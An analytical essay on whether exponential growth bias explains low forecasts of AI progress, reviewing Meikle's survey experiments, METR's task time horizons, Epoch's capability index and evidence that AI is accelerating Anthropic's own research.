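Exponential growth bias has become a popular explanation for why people expect AI to advance slowly. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* calculates that a quantity that doubles twice a year grows a millionfold in a decade, and argues that people miss this because they tend to extend trends in a straight line. The calculation is right, since twenty doublings multiply a quantity by 1,048,576. It is harder to show that straight-line thinking makes people expect slow progress, and few researchers have tested this.

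### Experiments on public expectations

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner reported two experiments with several hundred Americans. They concluded that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that they also reject unwelcome consequences of rapid progress, even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true.

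The University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* illustrates the bias by quoting Nathan Meikle, who asks whether one would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times. He puts the doubled penny at more than $184 billion. The correct sum is $2^{64}$ cents, or about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much. A penny passes $1 billion after 37 doublings and reaches $176 billion after 44, and the remaining 20 doublings multiply that by about a million. The mistake is probably just a wrong unit, but it shows how hard it is to sense that such a number is far too small.

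The press release gives no effect sizes. *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle's 2018 doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, describes six studies of the same two biases in detail. All participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. The results below come from the dissertation and may differ from those in the article.

| Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 213 | Say when computers could, or already did, perform 12 tasks | Median answers of 2020 to 2030 for four tasks that computers had performed by 2017 |
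| 388 | Say when AI would reach human level or pass a one-hour Turing test | Mostly earlier dates than AI experts had given |
| 455 | Guess what $1 becomes at 10% to 500% growth a year | 61% to 100% of guesses too low |
| 802 | Judge the 50-year result of a growth rate they had chosen | Slightly less agreement when computers overtook humans than when they overtook chimpanzees |
| 639 | Rate predictions about AI with neutral, pleasant or unpleasant consequences | Less agreement when the consequences were unpleasant |
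| 909 | Rate the claim that computers would help with, or take over, nearly all jobs by a given year | Less agreement with the unpleasant version, and slightly less when growth was fast |

### Old news and expected dates

Meikle ran the study of 12 tasks in September 2017. Earlier that year, the AI program Libratus had beaten four professional poker players in a 20-day tournament. The median participant nevertheless expected a computer to first beat a professional in 2020, and 7% said never. Meikle dates computers' ability to identify types of cancer to 2016, but the median participant expected it in 2030, and 15% said never.

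These answers show that people didn't know what AI could already do. They are little evidence of how people judge growth, because someone who simply hasn't heard of Libratus hasn't extrapolated anything. Meikle could also score only the tasks that AI had already performed, which made it easy to detect people who expected too little of AI but impossible to detect those who expected too much.

In the study of dates, Meikle expected the public to predict slower progress than experts did, but the public predicted faster progress. The median participant gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2055, compared with 2045 and 2075 for experts in an earlier survey. For the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a human in conversation, the 50% dates were 2030 for the public and 2040 for experts. The experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, so the public had seen several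 more years of progress. The experts' dates are also only opinions, so they can't serve as a benchmark for anyone else's.

Questions that ask for a date may be a poor way to detect exponential growth bias. In a study by Schonger and Sele, Swiss students were much less biased when they estimated how long growth would take than when they estimated how much growth there would be. A person could give a reasonable date for human-level AI and still have little idea how much more capable AI would be ten years later.

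The study of the growing dollar measured the bias directly but did not mention AI. Participants saw the balance for the first three years and then guessed it for years 20 and 40 without calculating. At 10% growth, 61% guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 50% growth, everyone guessed too low for year 40, when the correct balance was about $11 million. The reported errors imply a median guess of about $135, well above the $21 that straight-line growth would give, so most people had allowed for some compounding.

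Meikle concludes that people become less accurate when growth is faster or lasts longer. He measured accuracy by the size of the error in dollars, which would rise with the correct balance even if every guess were exactly 10% too low. Relative errors are better evidence for his conclusion. At 100% growth, the average guess was about a third of the correct balance after 20 years and 6% of it after 40.

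This result applies to forecasts of AI capabilities only if those capabilities compound, as the dollar does. Meikle's main reason for thinking they do is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades. But if a model gains five points on a test each time its computing power doubles, and that power doubles every year, its score rises by five points a year, and a straight-line forecast of the score is correct.

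### Growth rates that people chose themselves

The chimpanzee study comes closest to separating exponential growth bias from motivated reasoning. Half the participants compared computers with humans, and the other half compared them with chimpanzees. In the human version, participants first chose how intelligent humans are compared with computers, from a million times more intelligent to the reverse. They then chose how fast computers improve, from 1% to 250% a year, and the survey calculated how the two would compare after 50 years. Someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year read that computers would be approximately 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with the calculated result from 1 to 7.

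The survey calculated the compound growth, so respondents didn't have to judge it themselves. People who were reacting only to the large numbers should have objected equally in both versions. Average agreement was 4.29 in the version where computers overtook humans and 4.54 in the version where they overtook chimpanzees (p = 0.024), a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

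All of these averages are above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant leaned towards accepting the result. The difference could also have causes other than wishful thinking. It is easier to believe that a computer will outdo a chimpanzee, whether or not one likes the idea. Participants also chose their starting points and growth rates after reading which species the question was about, so the two groups may have been reacting to different numbers. And someone can think computers now improve by 50% a year without believing that this will continue for 50 years.

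At best, the study measures unwillingness to accept an unwelcome result. To measure exponential growth bias, it would also need a group who worked out the 50-year result for themselves.

In the study of pleasant and unpleasant consequences, participants read predictions such as that all cars would drive themselves by 2040. One group read only the prediction, another also read that people could therefore sleep or watch films on the way, and a third read that humans would no longer be permitted to drive. Across four predictions, average agreement was 4.16 with no consequence, 4.15 with a pleasant one and 3.66 with an unpleasant one. Meikle attributes the drop to motivated reasoning. But people may have good reasons to doubt a ban on human drivers, since it would need a new law, whereas being able to sleep in a self-driving car follows almost automatically.

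The final study varied both growth and consequences. Participants read that by 2018 computers would either replace humans in 50,000 of 125 million American jobs or help humans do those jobs. The number of jobs affected would then rise by 50,000, by 10% or by 50% a year. Participants rated the claim that essentially all jobs would be affected by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth they had read about. Agreement averaged 4.09 when the consequences were pleasant and 3.48 when they were unpleasant.

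| Growth in the number of jobs | Year in the claim | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 a year | 4516 | 3.99 |
| 10% a year | 2101 | 3.76 |
| 50% a year | 2055 | 3.63 |

Agreement fell as growth became faster, as one would expect if people underestimate compounding, but the top and bottom rows differ by only 0.20 standard deviations (p = 0.038). Meikle also predicted a stronger bias for unpleasant consequences but did not find this (p = 0.28). The last date is also wrong, because 50,000 jobs growing at 50% a year become 125 million in 2038. People in that group therefore judged an easier claim than the growth rate implied.

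Participants were almost as sceptical of the prediction for 4516 as of the one for 2055. They seem to have reacted to the idea of computers in every job and paid little attention to the date. Meikle's studies provide modest evidence that people resist unwelcome predictions about AI, and weaker evidence that they misjudge AI because they misjudge exponential growth.

### Developers, safety researchers and policymakers

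In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) review the literature on biases that could affect AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They chose biases that seemed relevant to AI, and they propose experiments but did not run any. The data they cite come from other subjects, and they argue that the findings apply to AI. Several of their examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses the average person at nearly everything.

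| Bias | Data from other subjects | Argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating the chance that at least one of several events occurs | People would rather bet on a 48% chance of seven successes in a row than on a 52% chance of at least one success in seven tries | People may underestimate the chance that any of many companies develops AGI |
| Conjunction fallacy, judging a specific event likelier than a general one that includes it | 85% of participants made the error in the original experiment and 58% in a replication | Policymakers may think AGI from one named company likelier than AGI from anyone, and regulate only that company |
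| Anchoring | People, including experts, adjust too little from the first number they hear | One respected researcher's date may pull other forecasts towards it |
| Hindsight bias | Participants in a laboratory showed less of it when they could reread their earlier reasoning | Developers may think that a failed safety method was obviously going to fail |

Some of these biases could lower forecasts even when the forecaster judges growth correctly. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of developing AGI by some date, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. A forecaster who considered the companies one by one might estimate a much lower figure. Other biases could raise forecasts. Roy-Stang and Davies note that people see patterns in random data, so a forecaster might mistake a lucky run of good results for a trend.

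The remedies are also untested on AI forecasts. In the replication, the share of people who committed the conjunction fallacy fell from 58% to 17% when they could consult two others. AI developers might benefit in the same way, but they talk to one another constantly, and they can't correct an assumption by discussion if they all share it.

### How long a task an AI model can complete

Forecasters need a measure of AI progress that they can check later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides one called the task time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task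 length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The four hours are the person's time, and the model may finish in minutes. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it reaches that success rate only on easier tasks.

Unlike a test score, the horizon has no upper limit, so it can grow exponentially for a long time. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them take people that long. If a set contained only five tasks of more than 16 hours, one extra success would raise a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR might then be unable to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 40, and a forecast that was off by a factor of two would look as accurate as a correct one. Until METR adds longer tasks, it also can't tell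 whether growth above 16 hours is continuing or slowing down.

The horizon is also a weaker guide to performance in ordinary jobs than its unit of time suggests. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, while ordinary work includes vague requests and colleagues who change their minds. A model that handles four-hour programming tasks may fail at an hour of such work.

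### Forecasts that were too low

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. The median expert predicted that the best AI score for 2026 would be 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The best score has already reached 33%.

Another question was how long METR's 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the horizon had already reached 3.1 hours in May. The forecast has not failed yet, but the horizon needed to grow only another 10% to reach it, which would take about a month even if it doubled only every seven months.

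Both results suggest that the experts underestimated progress, but two questions are a small sample. A median forecast should be too low about half the time, so even calibrated experts would be too low on two unrelated questions a quarter of the time. These two questions are also related, since one unexpectedly good model can raise both results. A fair assessment would have to include every question the panel has answered.

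The programming question is also a weak test for exponential growth bias. A score can't exceed 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long. Forecasters who extend a straight line from the early part of an S-curve would still guess too low, but so would forecasters who didn't expect the next model to be good at programming. The horizon is a better test, but one would still need to know what growth the experts had seen when they answered and what growth they expected.

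### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI. When the group later graded the scenario, it judged that events were moving more slowly than the scenario had described. This assessment is more credible because people grading their own predictions have a reason to be lenient.

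Progress can fall behind the scenario and still be exponential, because the group may have overestimated the growth rate. If a forecaster expects a quantity to double every four months and it doubles every six, the forecast will be twice the actual value after one year and four times the actual value after two.

Meikle asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 people on Mechanical Turk was 2055, which Meikle took as a sign that the public underestimates AI progress. In 2026, people still drive nearly all the miles in the United States, so the public's answer may prove more accurate than Russell's.

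On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" has at times moved later. This suggests that forecasters came to see their earlier dates as too optimistic, but it doesn't prove that those dates were mistaken. If someone thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening in any given year, their median date is about three years away. If a year passes without the event, the median is still about three years away, so it has moved a year later even though their view of the chances hasn't changed.

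### What a low forecast can mean

A low forecast of AI progress, like an official's low forecast of COVID-19 cases, does not prove exponential growth bias, because forecasters can arrive at a low number in several other ways.

Forecasters who give low numbers may know the curve and expect it to flatten. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds that its inflection point, after which the increases get smaller, has already passed. A forecaster who accepts that analysis has a reason to give a low number, whether or not the analysis is right.

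Forecasters may distrust the benchmark. Companies can train models on problems that resemble a well-known test, so a high score may overstate what a model can do elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect little change in people's jobs, but not to forecast a low score, since training for the test would raise it. Answers to a vague survey question about "AI progress" mix these two forecasts together.

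People may also discount forecasts of AI progress because they remember earlier hype. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Someone who knows of several such failed predictions might reasonably cut a confident forecast in half. This adjustment helps only if today's forecasts are as unreliable as the earlier ones.

A biased forecaster may have a bias other than exponential growth bias. *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* reports that people give less thought to how much unexpected events can speed up a trend than to how much they can slow it down. Someone who makes this error could compound the current growth rate correctly and still forecast too little progress, because they allowed for a shortage of computer chips but not for a breakthrough.

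### An experiment that could tell the reasons apart

Suppose researchers show forecasters a chart on which the 50% horizon has doubled every six months and now stands at one hour, and ask what METR will measure in two years. If the doubling continues, the answer is 16 hours, which is about the most METR can measure reliably. A forecaster who extrapolates linearly, adding an hour every six months, answers five hours. A forecaster who expects the doubling time to lengthen to a year answers four. The two forecasts are almost the same, but only the first involves exponential growth bias.

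The researchers would therefore also ask forecasters what the horizon would be if it kept doubling every six months, regardless of what they expect to happen. This question has a single correct answer. Further questions and randomly assigned information would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

| Reason for expecting little | Forecast of METR's figure | Answer if the doubling continues | What else would identify it |
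|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | 5 hours | 5 hours | The forecast rises after the person sees the compounded figure |
| Expecting growth to flatten | 4 hours | 16 hours | The person predicts a longer doubling time |
| Distrust of the benchmark | 16 hours | 16 hours | A low forecast only for tasks in real workplaces |
| Memory of past hype | Well below 16 hours | 16 hours | The forecast rises after the person reads about past forecasts that were too low |
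| Motivated reasoning | Well below 16 hours | 16 hours | The forecast is higher when the researchers describe pleasant consequences |
| Acceleration neglect | Well below 16 hours | 16 hours | The person allows for large setbacks but only small breakthroughs |

A test for motivated reasoning should vary only what people read beforehand and ask everyone for the same number. In Meikle's study, people rated the prediction and its consequence together, so they could have been rejecting only the consequence. Working out four doublings first may make people notice that their own forecast is too low, so half of the participants should make their forecast before that question.

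A person can have more than one of these reasons, and people who say they expect growth to flatten may be defending a number they got by drawing a straight line. Showing them the compounded figure helps test whether they are. Their explanation is probably sincere if their forecast does not change, but if it jumps, they had not realised what the growth on the chart would lead to.

The experiment should include AI developers and officials as well as the public, and the researchers should keep the forecasts until METR has measured the result. They could then check whether people who correctly answer the question about continued doubling also forecast better. If they don't, misjudging the future growth rate is a bigger problem in forecasting AI than misjudging how growth compounds.

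## How self-accelerating AI progress would look to people with the bias

In self-accelerating AI progress, AI systems do part of the research that improves AI, so each gain speeds up the next. No study appears to have tested how people judge such progress, but one can calculate what a person with exponential growth bias would expect, then consider how much of the growth researchers, officials and the public get to see.

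### A forecast date that keeps moving earlier

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every four months, and someone wants to know when it will reach ten times its present level. Call the present level 1, the threshold $R$ and the continuous growth rate $g$. The level after $t$ months is $e^{gt}$, which reaches the threshold when

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{g}$$

A person who linearizes expects the measure to keep rising at its present pace, by $g$ a month. They expect a level of $1 + gt$ and therefore a wait of

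$$t = \frac{R-1}{g}$$

With a doubling time of four months, $g$ is $\ln 2 / 4$, or about 0.173 a month. The true wait for a tenfold rise is 13 months, and the straight-line wait is 52 months. (A person who extends the total increase of the last four months, from 0.5 to 1, expects to wait even longer, 72 months.)

A person who extrapolates in a straight line overestimates the wait for an $R$-fold rise by a factor of $(R-1)/\ln R$, whatever the growth rate. That factor is 1.4 for a twofold rise, 3.9 for a tenfold rise and 145 for a thousandfold rise. In the example, a thousandfold rise takes 40 months, but the person expects it to take 480 years. The bias therefore does little harm when a threshold is close, but it makes a distant threshold seem irrelevant.

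If the person repeats the calculation every four months, the predicted date changes each time.

| Months elapsed | Level | True wait remaining | Straight-line wait remaining | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.3 months | 51.9 months | month 52 |
| 4 | 2 | 9.3 months | 23.1 months | month 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.3 months | 8.7 months | month 17 |
| 12 | 8 | 1.3 months | 1.4 months | month 13 |

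When the threshold is $R$ times the current level, the predicted date moves earlier by $R-1$ months each month. At the start, $R$ is 10, so the date moves up by nine months every month. To this person, AI progress seems to speed up dramatically within a year, although the growth rate is constant.

Most people would make a smaller error. In Stango and Zinman's formula, someone who underestimates the exponent by half expects the wait to be twice as long as it really is, which here means expecting 27 months. When Schonger and Sele asked Swiss students to give a date, they mostly got it right. The calculation therefore applies to someone who first pictures next year's level and then infers that the threshold is far away. Nobody has measured how often people reason this way about AI.

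### When the doubling time shrinks

If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI systems that help with research may only keep the doubling time constant. Growth becomes super-exponential if their help makes the doubling time shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The second then takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24, so $n$ doublings take $40(1 - 0.9^n)$ months.

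A tenfold rise, which is 3.32 doublings, then takes 11.8 months instead of 13.3. A thousandfold rise takes 26 months instead of 40.

| Months elapsed | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Constant doubling time | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Shrinking doubling time | 2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 29 | 96 | 415 |

The two lower rows differ by less than 10% after eight months but by a factor of more than six after two years. The formula reaches infinity at 40 months, so some limit would have to intervene before then.

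A forecaster who compounds correctly at a constant rate now also predicts the thousandfold rise too late, in month 40. If they update the doubling time after each doubling, their predicted date moves to month 36 after two doublings, month 33 after three and month 29 after five. The predictions of someone who linearizes also keep moving earlier. Repeatedly late forecasts, like a single low one, therefore don't prove exponential growth bias.

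Acceleration is hard to detect early in real data because other causes can produce the same first few results. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several explanations for an apparent jump in AI progress. One company may have been behind and caught up, or it may have used an unusually large amount of computing power for one round of training, an increase it could not repeat every few months. AI models may also have learned general skills that help on many long tasks, or AI may really be making researchers more productive.

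### Price bubbles in the laboratory

People do not always expect too little growth. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, analysed a market in which groups of six people forecast the price of an asset and earned more for accurate forecasts. The price depended only on what the six predicted:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{average forecast for the next period} + 3}{1.05}$$

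The asset's fundamental value was 60, and if everyone forecast 60, that was also the price. But if forecasts averaged 207, the price was 200. In several groups the price climbed far above 60, although participants could have calculated the fundamental value.

Hüsler and colleagues modelled the growth rate of the price's excess over 60 as a constant plus the latest excess times a multiplier. If the multiplier is zero, the excess grows exponentially, and if it is positive, the growth rate rises with the price. In the three groups they studied closely, the multiplier was indistinguishable from zero early in the bubble and clearly positive later. The price grew almost exponentially until about period 14 in one group and about period 20 in another, and then its growth rate rose in both.

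These participants evidently raised their forecasts by more and more, which is the opposite of what a person with exponential growth bias would do. But their own forecasts caused the growth, so someone who predicted a high price along with everyone else was right. They also looked only two periods ahead and saw new prices every round. The experiment shows that people can follow accelerating growth from one step to the next, but it leaves open whether they could predict where it leads after ten steps. No experiment seems to have tested that with a process that participants could not influence.

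### Three measures of the same progress

Whether the bias distorts someone's view of AI depends on which measure they look at. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks. The doubling time was a little over four months when measured from 2023, and about three months when measured from 2024.

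Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. A tenfold rise takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 10 months if it doubles every three. If three months is correct, a forecaster who assumes seven makes a bigger error, for rises of up to about 4.5-fold, than one who assumes three but extrapolates linearly. For larger rises, the linear extrapolation produces the bigger error.

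The horizon grows exponentially partly because METR expresses ability in units of time. In one version of its statistical model, an AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes follows from

$$\log(\text{odds of success}) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the AI's ability and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, the task length at which success and failure are equally likely, is therefore $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha/\beta$ rises by 3 every year, the horizon becomes eight times as long every year. Someone who extrapolates in a straight line would forecast ability correctly but greatly underestimate the horizon.

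The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, uses a similar ability score without converting it into time. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Another Epoch estimate is about 15 points a year. A straight-line forecast of such an index is correct as long as the slope stays the same.

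AI progress has sped up before. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. A new technique can therefore speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.

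A doubling of the horizon also does not always mean the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

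Anthropic publishes a third kind of measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Humans were still involved in every area measured.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic calculated the share from a sample of about 15,000 tasks in its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. A company that measures its own automation with its own product could easily get the share wrong, but the same error would have less effect on the measured change in the share if the method stayed constant.

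| Measure | If the recent growth rate continues for a year | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | 8 times as long | 3.1 times as long |
| Epoch's index | 14 points higher | 14 points higher |
| Share of research led by Claude, 26% in August 2026 | Over 100%, which is impossible | 76% |

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is almost five doublings. At that rate the share would pass 100% in November 2026, so its growth rate has to fall, and anyone who forecasts this is right. But research can speed up faster even while the share grows more slowly. If Claude did its part in no time and everything else took as long as before, a share of 26% would make research 1.35 times as fast, 50% would make it twice as fast, 75% four times and 90% ten times.

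This relationship is called Amdahl's law. It also explains why partial automation can disappoint, since the steps that people still do limit the total speed. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The actual speed-up could be lower than calculated because supervision takes time, or higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

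### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

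This estimate rests mostly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4.

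METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which weakens one of Todd's alternative explanations. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. A single increase in the rate of progress also does not show that the rate will keep rising, as it does in the example with shrinking doubling times.

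If the slope of such an index doubles, someone who extends the old slope makes a limited error, predicting half of the next year's gain. If the same change halved the horizon's doubling time from four months to two, the horizon would become 64 times as long in a year instead of 8 times.

### Researchers with logarithmic plots

No study has compared how researchers, officials and the public perceive accelerating AI progress, so the differences described here are inferred from their different positions. AI researchers usually see time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where they can extend the trend by eye without calculating compound growth. They should therefore be less prone to treat exponential growth as linear, but they may be slow to notice when the line starts to bend.

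In the example with shrinking doubling times, the measure is 31% above the exponential after a year. On a logarithmic axis, it has risen only 13% more, because it has doubled 3.4 times instead of 3. A researcher who expects a straight line could easily mistake this difference for noise. Epoch's 90% interval for a single model, o1-mini, runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to more than four months of progress at the current pace.

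METR's findings surprised even some specialists. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These people know how to read exponential growth, so they had presumably underestimated a change in its rate, or lacked the results of unreleased models, without which the acceleration is much harder to see.

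Researchers inside the companies have those results, but may overestimate how much AI affects their work. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

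### Officials with periodic reports

If a measure doubles every four months, an official who reads one report a year sees an eightfold increase between reports. The reports may also switch tests from year to year. Stanford HAI (2026) observes in its annual AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months. When the tests change, officials cannot directly compare this year's score with last year's, and they have little chance to notice compounding.

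Officials also tend to act at thresholds. The think tank IFP proposes that governments specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and shift resources away from them once they exceed a set level. Under such a rule, officials who can act immediately don't need to forecast anything. If they need time to prepare, they have to forecast when the threshold will be crossed, and the bias can make them start too late.

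Suppose officials want twelve months to prepare and forecast growth as a straight line. They start when their forecast puts the threshold twelve months away, which happens when the measure reaches about a third of the threshold. In fact, they have six and a half months left. If they receive reports only every six months, the measure could reach a third of the threshold just after one report, and the next would arrive two weeks before the measure reaches the threshold. To get twelve months, they would have to start at an eighth of the threshold, or at about a tenth if doubling times shrink as in the earlier example.

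A report that states only whether a company has crossed a threshold makes the trend harder to see. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was equally consistent with this figure and with 1.3, which would leave much more time.

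METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. It objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. METR also recommended larger staff surveys with finer answer options, and other indicators that would give earlier warning. If a survey asks only whether AI can replace a researcher, staff will answer "no" until it can, so the survey will give little warning.

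Poor information may therefore mislead officials more than poor intuition does. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledges that outsiders and policymakers find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. He also says the redactions are necessary to avoid helping others go faster.

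### A public that sees finished products

Most people encounter AI as a product that either does what they want or doesn't. Suppose someone tries a new model each year on a task that takes a person eight hours. Assume that the horizon starts at half an hour and doubles every four months, and that the odds of success double with it.

| Year | 50% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
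| 0 | 0.5 hours | 6% |
| 1 | 4 hours | 33% |
| 2 | 32 hours | 80% |
| 3 | 256 hours | 97% |

The horizon grows eightfold every year, but the user sees a product that almost always fails, then one that usually fails, then one that usually works. Between years 2 and 3, success improves by only 17 percentage points, much less than in the year before. The user might conclude that progress has slowed, when the task has become too easy to measure further progress. This mistake doesn't involve exponential growth bias, because success on a fixed task does follow an S-curve.

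Models also reach the public late. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time of METR's assessment. If the public receives models six months after training and horizons double every four months, the newest internal model has a horizon 2.8 times as long as the newest public one. If the doubling time drops to two months, the same delay produces an eightfold gap. People outside the company could increasingly underestimate its progress even if they judged every released model perfectly.

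Part of the public learns about the measures from news reports, which often simplify them. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that, according to METR, AI gets twice as good roughly every seven months. But a model that can complete software tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at anything else. Readers who notice no such improvement in their own use of AI may dismiss the figure, especially if, like some of Meikle and Bonner's participants, they dislike its implications.

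### Comparisons with early COVID-19

Several writers, including the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser in a 2025 essay, have compared the response to AI with the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* credits a version of this comparison to the philosopher Will MacAskill. When only about 300 people outside China had the virus, news outlets quoted experts who thought it was too early to be alarmed, while people who extrapolated the growth expected the virus to spread worldwide.

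The comparison correctly shows that a low present level is no evidence of a low future level. It is a weaker reason to expect AI progress to continue, because epidemiologists know why infections compound and what eventually limits them, while nobody has a comparably reliable account of why AI time horizons double. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is less robust for AI than it was for COVID-19. Even for COVID-19, people who projected American cases in late March 2020 by correctly applying the doubling rate got forecasts for two weeks later that were far too high.

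The same essay suggests that progress would remain explosive even if the trends slowed by a factor of five. That seems too strong for the time horizon, because a doubling time of seven months would lengthen to 35 months, and a tenfold rise would take almost ten years.

### The argument that every curve flattens

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found an inflection point in June 2025.

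Ge and colleagues' fit depends heavily on the newest models, because it minimises the squared error in the horizon itself. A 20% error on a model with a two-hour horizon counts far more than predicting 4 minutes for an early model with a 2-minute horizon. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal ratios. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but Ge and colleagues point out that the two are not directly comparable.

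They also suggest why growth has looked exponential. In their model, an AI's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, and each follows its own S-curve. Reasoning improved quickly just as basic ability began to level off, so the product kept climbing. Growth would then continue only as long as researchers keep finding new techniques to take over from old ones. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative and say the data alone cannot rule out either curve.

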